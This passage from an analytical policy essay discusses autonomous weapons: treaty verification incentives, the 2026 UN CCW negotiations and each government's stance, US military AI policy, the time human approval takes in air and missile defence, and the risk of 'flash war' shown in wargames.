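Scharre and Lamberth also consider rules about behaviour, such as how closely an uncrewed warship may approach another ship. A rival can observe a breach with its own radar, without knowing anything about the warship's software. Such rules could help prevent the accidental wars that Altmann and Sauer fear, but they wouldn't help establish who chose a target on land. Controls on chips would work best if forbidden weapons needed rare, specialised ones, but current drones can use a $249 computer made for hobbyists and small companies.

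### The cost of finding out late

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that no higher authority can enforce an arms agreement between states, so states generally rely on reciprocity. Each keeps its promise because the other would stop complying if it didn't. That threat is weaker if cheating takes a long time to discover.

If the two states play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier every year, each gets 3 points a year while both hold back. A state that secretly builds autonomous weapons gets 4 points a year until the other state finds out. Both then build forever, and it gets 2 points a year.

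Let *k* be the number of years before discovery, and let *d* be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this one. If *d* is 0.9, a point next year is worth 0.9 points now, and a point the year after is worth 0.81. A government that cheats gains one point a year for *k* years, which is worth (1 − *d^k*) / (1 − *d*) today. It loses one point every year after that, which is worth *d^k* / (1 − *d*) today. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which requires *d^k* to be at least one half.

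| Years before discovery (*k*) | Smallest *d* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

Delays of 7 or 20 years are realistic. A country that cheats keeps its advantage until its rival responds, so *k* should include the time between discovery and response. Russia's tests of missiles that broke the 1987 treaty came to light in 2012, but the United States didn't formally accuse Russia until 2014 or leave the treaty until 2019, so the response alone took seven years. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for about 20 years after the treaty banning such weapons.

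A government with a *d* of 0.9 would hold back if cheating took six years to discover, but not if it took seven. Fear of war lowers *d*, because a government that expects the agreement to end soon has less to gain from keeping it. If it sees a 30% chance each year of a war that ends the agreement, *d* can be no higher than 0.7. It would then hold back only if the other side would discover cheating within a year, since 0.7 squared is 0.49. Five countries left the landmine treaty because they feared war, and the same fear would make a secret breach more tempting.

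The model is pessimistic in assuming that a side gains by cheating while the other complies. In a stag hunt, each side does better by complying if the other does, so slow detection matters only because it makes each side less sure of the other. The model also leaves out false accusations. If investigators wrongly blamed one side in one year out of ten, and the other always responded by building the weapons, the agreement would last about ten years on average even if both sides were honest.

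The delay could matter less if software can turn piloted drones into autonomous ones overnight. Provided that both sides had already developed and tested the software, a state that discovered a breach could catch up quickly, and the cheat's advantage might last only weeks. A treaty that banned the development of autonomous weapons would prevent this quick response, while one that banned only their use would leave both sides ready to retaliate.

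The threat of retaliation has never protected everyone, though. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Syria's government used it on civilians who couldn't retaliate in kind. Two armies with similar drones might deter each other from letting software select and attack soldiers. An insurgent group or a town without drones would have to rely on outsiders to discover the attack and punish the attacker.

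## Whether the main military states will bind themselves

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013 without agreeing on any binding rules. In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating one. Most wanted to, but in the early hours of 21 November the conference ended with an agreement to spend two more years working on a document that may never be legally binding.

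### Thirteen years of talks

Christof Heyns, an independent expert who reported to the Human Rights Council on unlawful killings, brought the subject to the UN. In 2013 he warned that autonomous weapons might target civilians, as Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalls in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. CCW members held informal talks the next year, then set up a group of governmental experts that first met in 2017. In 2019 the members adopted eleven non-binding principles. After their 2021 conference failed to start negotiations, they asked the experts to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding.

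In 2023, 164 states, including the United States, voted for a first resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Russia and India voted against it, and China and Israel abstained. The resolution asked for little more than a report from the secretary-general, so it was easy to support.

### The September text

On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text also set out elements for a possible instrument, including the phrase "control and human judgment".

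The majority made substantial concessions on the draft. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the talks. That requirement went further than what the ICRC asks for, and it might also have covered decision-support systems, where a person is supposed to be checking already. In June, a Pentagon official had promised that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions. American delegates evidently didn't want an international rule so close to that promise. Their refusal shows that other states can't rely on the promise, but not that it was false, since governments often keep a practice while refusing to make it an obligation.

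### What 163 votes were for

Supporters next needed a mandate to negotiate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). The seven countries did not say what the protocol should prohibit. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

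On 22 October, 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The next day, Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant conference committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

The General Assembly's committee voted again on 29 October. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, which had boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo shortly before the November conference, according to *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous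 weapons* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The majority was almost the same size as in 2023, but this resolution asked for much more, and the United States had moved from voting for to voting against.

The 163 yes votes do not amount to promises to sign a treaty, since an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines. The CCW also has only 128 members, so at least 35 of the states voting yes had no say in its decision. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and more than 70 ready to start negotiating. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of supporters at 98. Khaama Press, summarising Reuters, gives about 100. A campaign has reason to count generously, but even a somewhat lower figure would be a clear majority of the CCW's members.

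### Washington's case against a treaty

In a working paper on 4 November, the United States proposed that the experts work for five more years on a non-binding instrument instead of a treaty (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). It argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for states that joined and those that didn't. It also denied that anyone had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and said that autonomy, used appropriately, could reduce the risk to civilians.

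Washington wanted five years for the rules, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that they would be quick. Schialer wanted a draft treaty in two years, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states have agreed treaties in 15 months. But her figure may be too hopeful for the CCW, which adopted its last protocol in 2003.

Washington has a better point about separate regimes, because allies that fight together would find it awkward to follow different rules. But voluntary rules can produce the same result, since each government decides how far to follow them. The claim about civilians is true of some weapons but not necessarily of others. Autonomous missile defence and terminal guidance may well save civilians, but evidence about those functions doesn't show that a drone hunting trucks without a radio link would do the same.

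### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On the first day of the conference, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Delegates had to continue in informal sessions, which delayed discussion of the substantive issues. The table shows what happened to the main proposal after that, based mostly on Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

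| When | Proposal | What supporters had lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet, except a one-year deadline |
| Thursday evening | The same, with all its operative parts in brackets and weaker wording as an alternative | Agreement on the main terms |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly spells out existing law | A clear commitment to new rules |
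| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements | A fully binding result |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any assurance that part of it would bind |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

The 2:00 text left the legal question open, but Russia reportedly still rejected it because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Even voluntary guidelines can contain prohibitions, so Russia seems to have been resisting more than a treaty. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept any negotiations. This may have been true or a bargaining tactic, and the other delegations could not check before morning.

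The final agreement gives a group of governmental experts two years to work out an instrument by consensus. According to Anews, the experts can also recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. That recommendation would then need consensus approval from CCW members. No state has promised to negotiate a treaty, prohibit anything, or hold back a weapon while the experts work.

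Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. She said one was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to act on the October vote. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

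Nakamitsu is right about the wording, since the experts could still recommend a protocol. The mandate is also slightly stronger than the last one, because states went beyond the 2023 phrase "consider and formulate", which was proposed on Thursday as one alternative to "negotiate". Russia and the United States have always been able to veto any move towards binding rules in the CCW, so the veto Løvold objects to is not new. They did gain two years without any commitment to discuss prohibitions.

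### What each government wanted

| Government | What it asked for or did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument |
| Russia | Open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines |
| Israel | No binding rules; voted against the October resolution |
| China | Expressed support for a protocol, or readiness to support one |
| India | Was not among the five that voted no in October, as it had been in 2023 |
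| Britain | Stayed out of the 50-state call and preferred a non-binding agreement |
| France and Germany | Joined the 50-state call, but reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement |
| The seven proposers | A draft protocol in 2027 |

The reports on France and Germany seem to contradict each other, although both ultimately come from the Guardian. Perhaps the two governments wanted negotiations but not a fully binding result. During the conference, France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding measures. Such a mix could, for example, make a ban on targeting people binding and leave limits on area and duration to national policy.

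Britain's position is less ambiguous and apparently unpopular. In a survey by the polling firm Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. But the institute campaigns for a treaty, and people answering a survey about "AI weapons" don't have to weigh what the army might lose.

The opponents also behaved differently. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation had dragged out the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept. The US government still opposed a treaty, but it said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at the Asia-Pacific summit. A government that won't accept the word "negotiate" is harder to deal with than one that, like the United States, accepts the aim and disputes the means.

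Ukraine was among the states that supported a new protocol or said they were ready to, although it has a stronger military reason than most to keep its options open. Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, none of which is fighting a war on the scale of Ukraine's, preferred a non-binding agreement. The danger a country faces therefore doesn't fully predict its position, though Ukraine also needs the goodwill of European governments that favour new rules.

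### What the United States is doing at home

In January 2026, the Pentagon promised an "AI-first" force in a memo, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth said the national security risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning that he would rather field AI that sometimes departs from its makers' intentions than field it late. In June, President Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

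The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 was still the reference point in July, when Tan argued for updating its definitions without overhauling them. The June order set a 90-day deadline for a new version, which fell in early September, about when the experts in Geneva were finishing their text. For a rival, the directive is a poor substitute for a treaty, even if its current rules are good, because the president can have it rewritten in three months.

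On 30 September, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which will build autonomous and robotic systems and provide them to the rest of the military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* says a four-star officer will lead the command, the first new one since the command for space in 2019. It can buy piloted drones and ground robots as well as autonomous weapons, so its creation doesn't show that the United States will field drones that hunt for people. But it gives autonomy a powerful advocate inside the military, which could make future limits harder to pass.

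Two weeks later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon follows its own guidelines for responsible AI. The auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way, including target recognition and surveillance tools. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of the ten posts it was allowed.

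Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The GAO's Alissa Czyz also pointed out that the guidelines aren't binding. The staffing figure is more worrying, because it doesn't depend on the sample. By 22 October, the Pentagon had accepted the auditors' recommendations to fix the staffing and clarify who was responsible, but hadn't carried them out.

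The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed something firmer. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and say what that requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the military would have to:

- let human operators supervise the systems and intervene or end an operation
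- include a fail-safe way to take manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- log failures and near misses in a central database

The draft would also make the Pentagon's existing weapons reviews a legal requirement and bar autonomous systems from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

The first requirement, read literally, would stop the US military from fielding a drone like the later V2Us, which had no means of outside communication. That goes further than the directive, which lets a commander exercise judgement before launch. The target records could also help outside inspectors under a future treaty. But the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and a lawyer could argue that choosing the area and the mission counts as supervision. The testing office that would have to check the weapons also faces a proposed budget cut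 of two-thirds.

Republicans on the committee accepted a text that came largely from senior Democrats, so the idea of legal limits has support in both parties. For the text to become law, the full Senate and the House must still agree on the same wording, and the president must sign it. Even then, Congress could repeal it the following year without consulting another country. A rival would be unwise to give up its own weapons in response, but the law would make it easier for the United States to accept a similar rule in a treaty.

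### When a supplier refuses

Early in 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on a podcast that he had clashed with the company over this. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly to keep foreign adversaries out of American military systems.

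A refusal like this works best when the customer can't easily go elsewhere. OpenAI, Google and xAI had won Pentagon contracts at the same time as Anthropic, so the military could look for a more willing supplier. Models like Claude are also more useful for planning and directing operations than for steering a small drone. The makers of a Molniya can download the recognition software it needs, which companies like Anthropic don't control and so can't withhold.

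Anthropic also objected partly because, it argued, today's models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which leaves room to supply more reliable models for that purpose later. Even so, its refusal forced officials to publicly defend a use they might have preferred to settle in a contract. It also showed other companies that they can lose more than the contract if they refuse. A treaty or national law would protect such companies better than their own usage policies can, because it would bind the government too.

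### China's narrow ban

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. Its 2022 working paper described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any point during a task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. China would allow other autonomous weapons as long as people keep control of them.

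Critics object that hardly any useful weapon has all five features. A V2U without a modem seems to have the first three. But its software searches for particular kinds of target, and there is no sign that it rewrites its own rules in flight, so it would probably fall outside the ban. If one feature were enough, the ban would absurdly cover even rifles, because they are lethal. A sensible rule would have to fall somewhere between these two readings, but China hasn't said where.

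China's openness to a protocol is therefore weak evidence that it would give up anything. It could sign a ban on its own terms and keep the drone swarms it shows on television. It also risks little by supporting negotiations that Russia is sure to block. Negotiators could test how serious China is by asking it to name one weapon already in production that its proposed ban would forbid.

### "Never" or "not yet"

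Governments could still agree to a treaty after thirteen years without one, because their positions can change. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but, after a change of president, voted against the one in 2026, while India stopped voting no. The United States moved away from a treaty, however, and the new command and the January memo make a quick return less likely.

Of the main military states, Russia seems the least likely to bind itself. It voted against both resolutions and wouldn't accept negotiations even on a text whose legal force was undecided. It has probably also fielded an autonomous weapon. A different government or the end of the war in Ukraine might change its position, but nothing in the talks so far suggests that better drafting would.

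Because the CCW works by consensus, a failure there tells us much less than it seems to about the opponents other than Russia. Stop Killer Robots counts about a dozen states against a binding instrument. Suppose each of twelve states had an 80% chance of dropping its objections by 2028, and each decided independently. The chance that all twelve would do so is 0.8 to the twelfth power, or about 7%, even though each one is likely to. If the other eleven are instead relying on Russia to block an agreement, and would drop their objections if Russia did, the chance that all twelve agree is the same as the chance that Russia does.

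The experts' meetings in 2027 should give a better idea of whether the main military states will bind themselves. If the draft contained even one firm prohibition, for example on weapons that target people, supporters would regain much of what they lost that Saturday morning. It would be more significant if the American delegation accepted a duty to keep weapons under supervision, especially if Congress had already made that duty law. If delegates instead spend the year arguing about observers and the meaning of "elaborate", the mandate will mainly have caused delay.

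In 2028, the experts can recommend a binding protocol, recommend something weaker, or fail to agree. If Russia and the United States let a protocol through, "not yet" will have been a better answer than "no" to whether they will bind themselves. If they still insist on voluntary guidelines after two more years of work, it will be reasonable to plan as if they won't bind themselves in the foreseeable future. The hundred or so states that want a treaty would then have to decide whether to write one without those two countries, though the mandate doesn't require them to wait until 2028 to start.

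## How much time human approval costs, and what removing it risks

An army can follow a rule requiring human approval for each attack only if there is time to give that approval. The time available depends on how far away the crew first sees the threat, how fast it is moving, how long a weapon takes to reach it, and how many threats arrive together. The two examples below use realistic but illustrative numbers and don't describe any particular ship or air-defence battery.

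### One missile and 39 seconds

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves so that the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar for as long as possible. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 4.12 × (√20 + √5) = 27.6 km away. The factor of 4.12 accounts for the Earth's curvature and the slight bending of radar waves in air. At 700 metres a second, roughly twice the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 39 seconds.

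The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar needs 8 seconds to confirm the missile's track, the ship's interceptors fly at 1,000 metres a second, and the captain wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km away. The missile gets that close after 32 seconds. An interceptor takes 5 seconds to fly that far, so the crew must launch it by 27 seconds. Subtracting the first 8 seconds leaves 19 for approval. A trained officer who was expecting an attack could probably decide in that time.

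But an officer who used all 19 seconds would leave time for only one shot. To fire again after a miss, the crew has to launch the first interceptor early enough to see it fail. If they need 3 seconds to recognise a miss, the officer has less than 6 seconds to approve the first launch. If each interceptor hits 70% of the time, two shots give the ship a 91% chance of stopping the missile. An officer who takes ten seconds instead of five lowers that chance to 70%, because the crew can then fire only once. The crew could avoid this by firing two interceptors at once, if they had enough of them.

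A ship's last defence against a missile is usually a gun. If the gun has a range of 2 km, a supersonic missile can cross that distance in under three seconds. Nobody can approve a shot in that time, so the gun must already be in automatic mode.

### Sixty-four drones and two operators

Attack drones are much slower than missiles but can come in large numbers. Suppose a radar detects 64 of them, all 20 km from a power station and flying towards it at 50 metres a second. The defenders must stop them at least 5 km out, using interceptor drones that take off from the power station and fly at 125 metres a second. The attackers reach the 5 km line after 15,000 ÷ 50 = 300 seconds. An interceptor needs 5,000 ÷ 125 = 40 seconds to get there, so the last one must launch no later than 260 seconds after detection.

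Two operators share the work, and each approves one launch at a time. At 10 seconds per target, each operator approves 26, so 52 of the 64 attackers face an interceptor and 12 get through. At 8 seconds per target, each approves 32, which covers all 64 with 4 seconds to spare. A two-second delay per target can therefore determine whether human approval keeps up with the attack. An interface could easily add that delay by requiring operators to zoom in on each target or confirm each order twice.

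Other changes matter at least as much. The table assumes that each approval still takes 10 seconds.

| Change | Time for approvals | Targets the operators can clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 260 seconds | 52 |
| The radar sees the drones at 25 km | 360 seconds | 72 |
| A third operator joins | 260 seconds | 78 |
| Operators approve targets in pairs | 260 seconds | 104 |
| The drones fly twice as fast | 110 seconds | 22 |

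Doubling the drones' speed cuts the number of targets cleared by more than half. Approving targets in pairs saves the most time against faster drones, but it gives the operators less chance to notice a friendly aircraft among the attackers.

The interceptors are a weak point too. If each one hits 80% of the time and the battery has only 64, about 13 attackers get through even with instant approval, which is about as many as the two operators miss by taking ten seconds. A commander in this position might get more protection from spare interceptors than from removing the operators.

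### Where to put the decision

A Ukrainian project called ALITA closely resembles this example. Kokhanovskyy, who described the drone test near Bakhmut, is building it through his company Aero Center to shoot down Shahed attack drones, reconnaissance drones and helicopters. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of an Ars Technica report, the battery will have 16 launchers and 64 interceptors with a top speed of 450 km/h, or 125 metres a second. The interceptors will take off automatically when a threat appears, but an operator will give the final command to ram the target or explode. Two people will run the battery, which is supposed to cut the staff needed by 70–80%. According to the report, it should be ready around October 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) says that ALITA needs people only at the last step "for now".

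ALITA's designers thought two people were enough for 64 interceptors, but they had not shown this in combat. Its operators decide at a different point from those in the example, which changes how much time they have. If all 64 interceptors took off as soon as the radar detected the attackers, the two groups would approach each other at 175 metres a second and meet after 114 seconds. Unless the battery staggered its launches or the interceptors could wait, the operators would face 64 decisions at almost the same moment.

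Censor.NET, a Ukrainian news site, reports that an interceptor called LITAVR slows down a few hundred metres from its target and follows it until the operator confirms the attack. The operator presses only two buttons, Start and Intercept. If the 64 interceptors in the example could do this, the operators would have from second 114 to second 300 to confirm the attacks, or just under 6 seconds per target. Approving each launch instead would give them about 8 seconds per target. But an operator who decides later gets a clear picture from the interceptor, which is by then close to the target, whereas one who approves the launch may have only a radar track.

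Other Ukrainian systems put the human decision at different points. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors* describes a system, already tested in combat near Kharkiv, that automates 95% of the interception. The operator chooses a target and orders the attack, and the software does the rest. An interceptor made by WIY Drones flies itself to the right area, and then the pilot confirms the target and sets off the warhead by hand. The company has tested automatic detonation and is refining it, according to LB.ua's *WIY Drones представила автономну систему перехоплення повітряних цілей* (2026). With automatic detonation, there would still be a human in the loop, because the operator would choose the target.

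Combat results suggest that waiting for approval often isn't what limits how many drones a crew shoots down. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* reports that a two-person crew set a Ukrainian record by shooting down 23 Shaheds in one engagement, using interceptors that cost about $2,500 each. But in dev.ua's *Out of over three hundred crews of the Air Force*, a Ukrainian colonel said that of more than 300 air force crews, 66 shot down over ten Shaheds in a year and 170 shot down none. The crews with none probably had few drones come within reach, or weren't directed to them in time. A few seconds' wait for approval is a less likely explanation. The dev.ua article names managing the crews as the main challenge.

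### Attacks that can wait

Attacks on many ground targets leave plenty of time for a person to decide. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes almost three hours to reach a fuel depot 500 km away, and the depot will not move in that time. A ten-minute review before launch would add 6% to that time, or nothing if the officer did it while the crew prepared the drone. Someone should check again for civilians just before the strike, which is possible if the drone has a working link.

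Software can save far more time in planning an attack than in approving it. The US Air Force began testing this in April 2025 with a two-week trial in Las Vegas, where service members and software developers built tools to speed up battle management. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the trial, the first in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming).

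In the second trial, in August 2025, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people working alone, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The Pentagon says two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that they were about as accurate as people. In one case only 70% of the recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%.

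The number of solutions is a poor measure of usefulness, because the software produced 300 for each of the 20 problems and a commander needs only a few good ones. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of the 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours to check an hour's output. If 70% were valid, 1,800 would be unusable, so the officer would depend heavily on the software to rank the solutions. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* is more cautious than the official announcement and quotes an official who thinks a human still has to decide whether a recommendation is right.

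The third trial, in September 2025, tested more complete plans, which had to account for risk, fuel, timing and routes. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Human machine teaming in battle management* says the software produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best program's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable. Air Force training doesn't typically cover the scenario used, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). People would probably do better in a situation they had trained for, and a real enemy would try to mislead the software.

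Even if the results held up in war, they wouldn't show that anyone should remove human approval. Suppose an officer needs 5 minutes to review any plan. Including the review, a plan written by people then takes 24 minutes, and one written by software takes 6. The army saves 18 minutes while keeping the review, and would save only 5 more by dropping it. But the review now takes up most of the total time, so it will look like the obvious thing to cut next.

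The American campaign against Iran in 2026 shows how a fast pace of strikes can be misleading. Defense One (2026) reported that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, citing statements from US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and other military units. That averages about one target every 86 seconds. Areej writes in Homeland Security Newswire that AI-assisted systems helped achieve this pace.

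But nobody had to choose and approve a target every 86 seconds. The attack followed "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against those targets, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. The first targets included headquarters, missile sites and air defences, many of which can't move or rarely do. If planners had reviewed 1,000 targets over three months, they would have had about 11 a day. People could have approved them all properly at that pace, though the figures don't show whether they did.

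Later figures better show the pace once the campaign was under way. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days, or roughly 420 a day after the first day. By 6 April, CENTCOM had counted more than 13,000, or about 280 a day after those 13 days. The pace may have fallen because the prepared list ran out, but there were also fewer Iranian targets left to hit, and the United States may have flown fewer missions. Even 280 a day is about one every five minutes, so checking them carefully would take several teams.

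These targets weren't all fixed, and the later ones probably included launchers and vehicles that American forces found during the campaign. For those, the time between finding a target and losing it matters more than the daily total. If a launcher drives away after ten minutes, there is time for a short review if the drone is already overhead, but perhaps not if an aircraft has to fly there first.

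### When both sides remove the pause

Human approval causes delay, but it also gives someone a chance to notice that the machine is wrong. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer monitoring satellite data, saw the word "Launch" appear on his screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). He correctly judged that the system was wrong, partly because a real American attack would have involved far more missiles than it showed. He had several minutes to think, while the officer on the ship in the first example would have had seconds.

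If two rivals both removed this pause, their weapons could start the kind of accidental war that Altmann and Sauer fear. Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war" and compares it to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. Regulators found that a large investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to American share prices, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which increased the volume and made the first program sell even faster.

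At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close. Then a safety mechanism at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price stabilised and began to recover, and within about half an hour shares had regained most of their sudden losses. The fall happened even though each program followed its instructions, as did the Amazon sellers' programs that drove up the price of a textbook.

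A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too sharply. It works because the exchange handles every order and can stop everyone at once, so no trader loses out to a competitor by stopping. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, as they did with many of the most absurd trades that day.

Nobody can make two opposing navies pause their weapons at the same time. If only one pauses, it may lose its ships, and nobody can reverse a sinking afterward.

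The comparison exaggerates how fast a war could escalate, though. Trading programs react in thousandths of a second, but a missile takes seconds or minutes to arrive, and ships eventually run out of missiles. After an accidental battle, leaders would usually still have to decide whether to continue fighting. By then sailors would be dead and each side would be convinced that the other had fired first, so even a short battle could lead to a war.

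A simple calculation shows how much a pause might help. Suppose two rivals' autonomous ships meet 1,000 times a year, and in one meeting out of 10,000, software on one ship fires by mistake and the other ship automatically fires back. Suppose also that a person on either side would prevent nine out of ten of these exchanges, by cancelling the first shot or withholding the reply.

| Who keeps a person able to stop it | Chance of an exchange in one year | Chance in ten years |
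|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 10% | 63% |
| One side | 1% | 10% |
| Both sides | 0.1% | 1% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A small error rate becomes dangerous over many encounters, and one side can reduce the danger considerably even if its rival won't. The second person helps less if the same misleading signal fools both. Nine out of ten may also be too optimistic, because people in a hurry often miss a machine's mistakes.

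Fear of a rival's autonomous weapons can be dangerous even without an error. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz examines the greater speed of these weapons and the reduction in human control. If a government thinks a rival's faster forces could defeat it before it can react, it has more reason to strike first in a crisis or to let its own weapons fire without waiting for human approval. It may also assume the worst about how the rival has programmed its weapons.

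Both states could end up in a war that neither wanted even if their weapons worked perfectly. Requiring human approval may make a navy safer from accidental war, but only if its rival knows about the requirement and doesn't see the delay as an opportunity to attack.

### What one wargame can tell us

Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, explored this danger through a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players managed an international conflict with a mix of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous forces, and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. Some used these settings to signal resolve, reasoning that an opponent would be more careful around weapons that might respond without waiting for orders.

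This resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it, they crash. Putting a weapon in autonomous mode is an even worse signal than throwing away a steering wheel, because the other side can't easily see it. An opponent who doesn't know about it has no reason to be more careful.

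In the RAND game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that an opponent wants to de-escalate. A captain might recognise that a rival ship had turned away to end a confrontation, while software that checked only the ship's distance and speed might mistake the turn for preparation for an attack. The game also suggested that crewed forces might deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because killing people is a more serious step than destroying a drone.

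One game shows that accidental escalation is possible, but it is very weak evidence of how likely it is. If escalation happened in the only game played, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The players also knew that nobody would die, and the designers decided what the autonomous systems could do. With slower systems or different players, the crisis might have ended peacefully.

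War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues for wargames run like scientific experiments, many times and under controlled conditions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* comes closer to this standard. In early 2023, its researchers randomly varied what players in a crisis game knew about a rival great power's AI capabilities. They found no observable effect on strategy. Players tended to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools regardless of what they knew about the rival's AI.

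This result is reassuring about how leaders behave when they have time to think. But the CSIS games tested reactions to uncertainty about a rival's AI, while the escalation in the RAND game came from the speed of the weapons. Both findings could be correct, since leaders might respond calmly to a rival's AI for weeks and still lose control in a minute if the two sides' ships started shooting at each other. To find out how likely that is, researchers would have to repeat the RAND game many times, with the human pause switched on in half of the games.

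### Building circuit breakers

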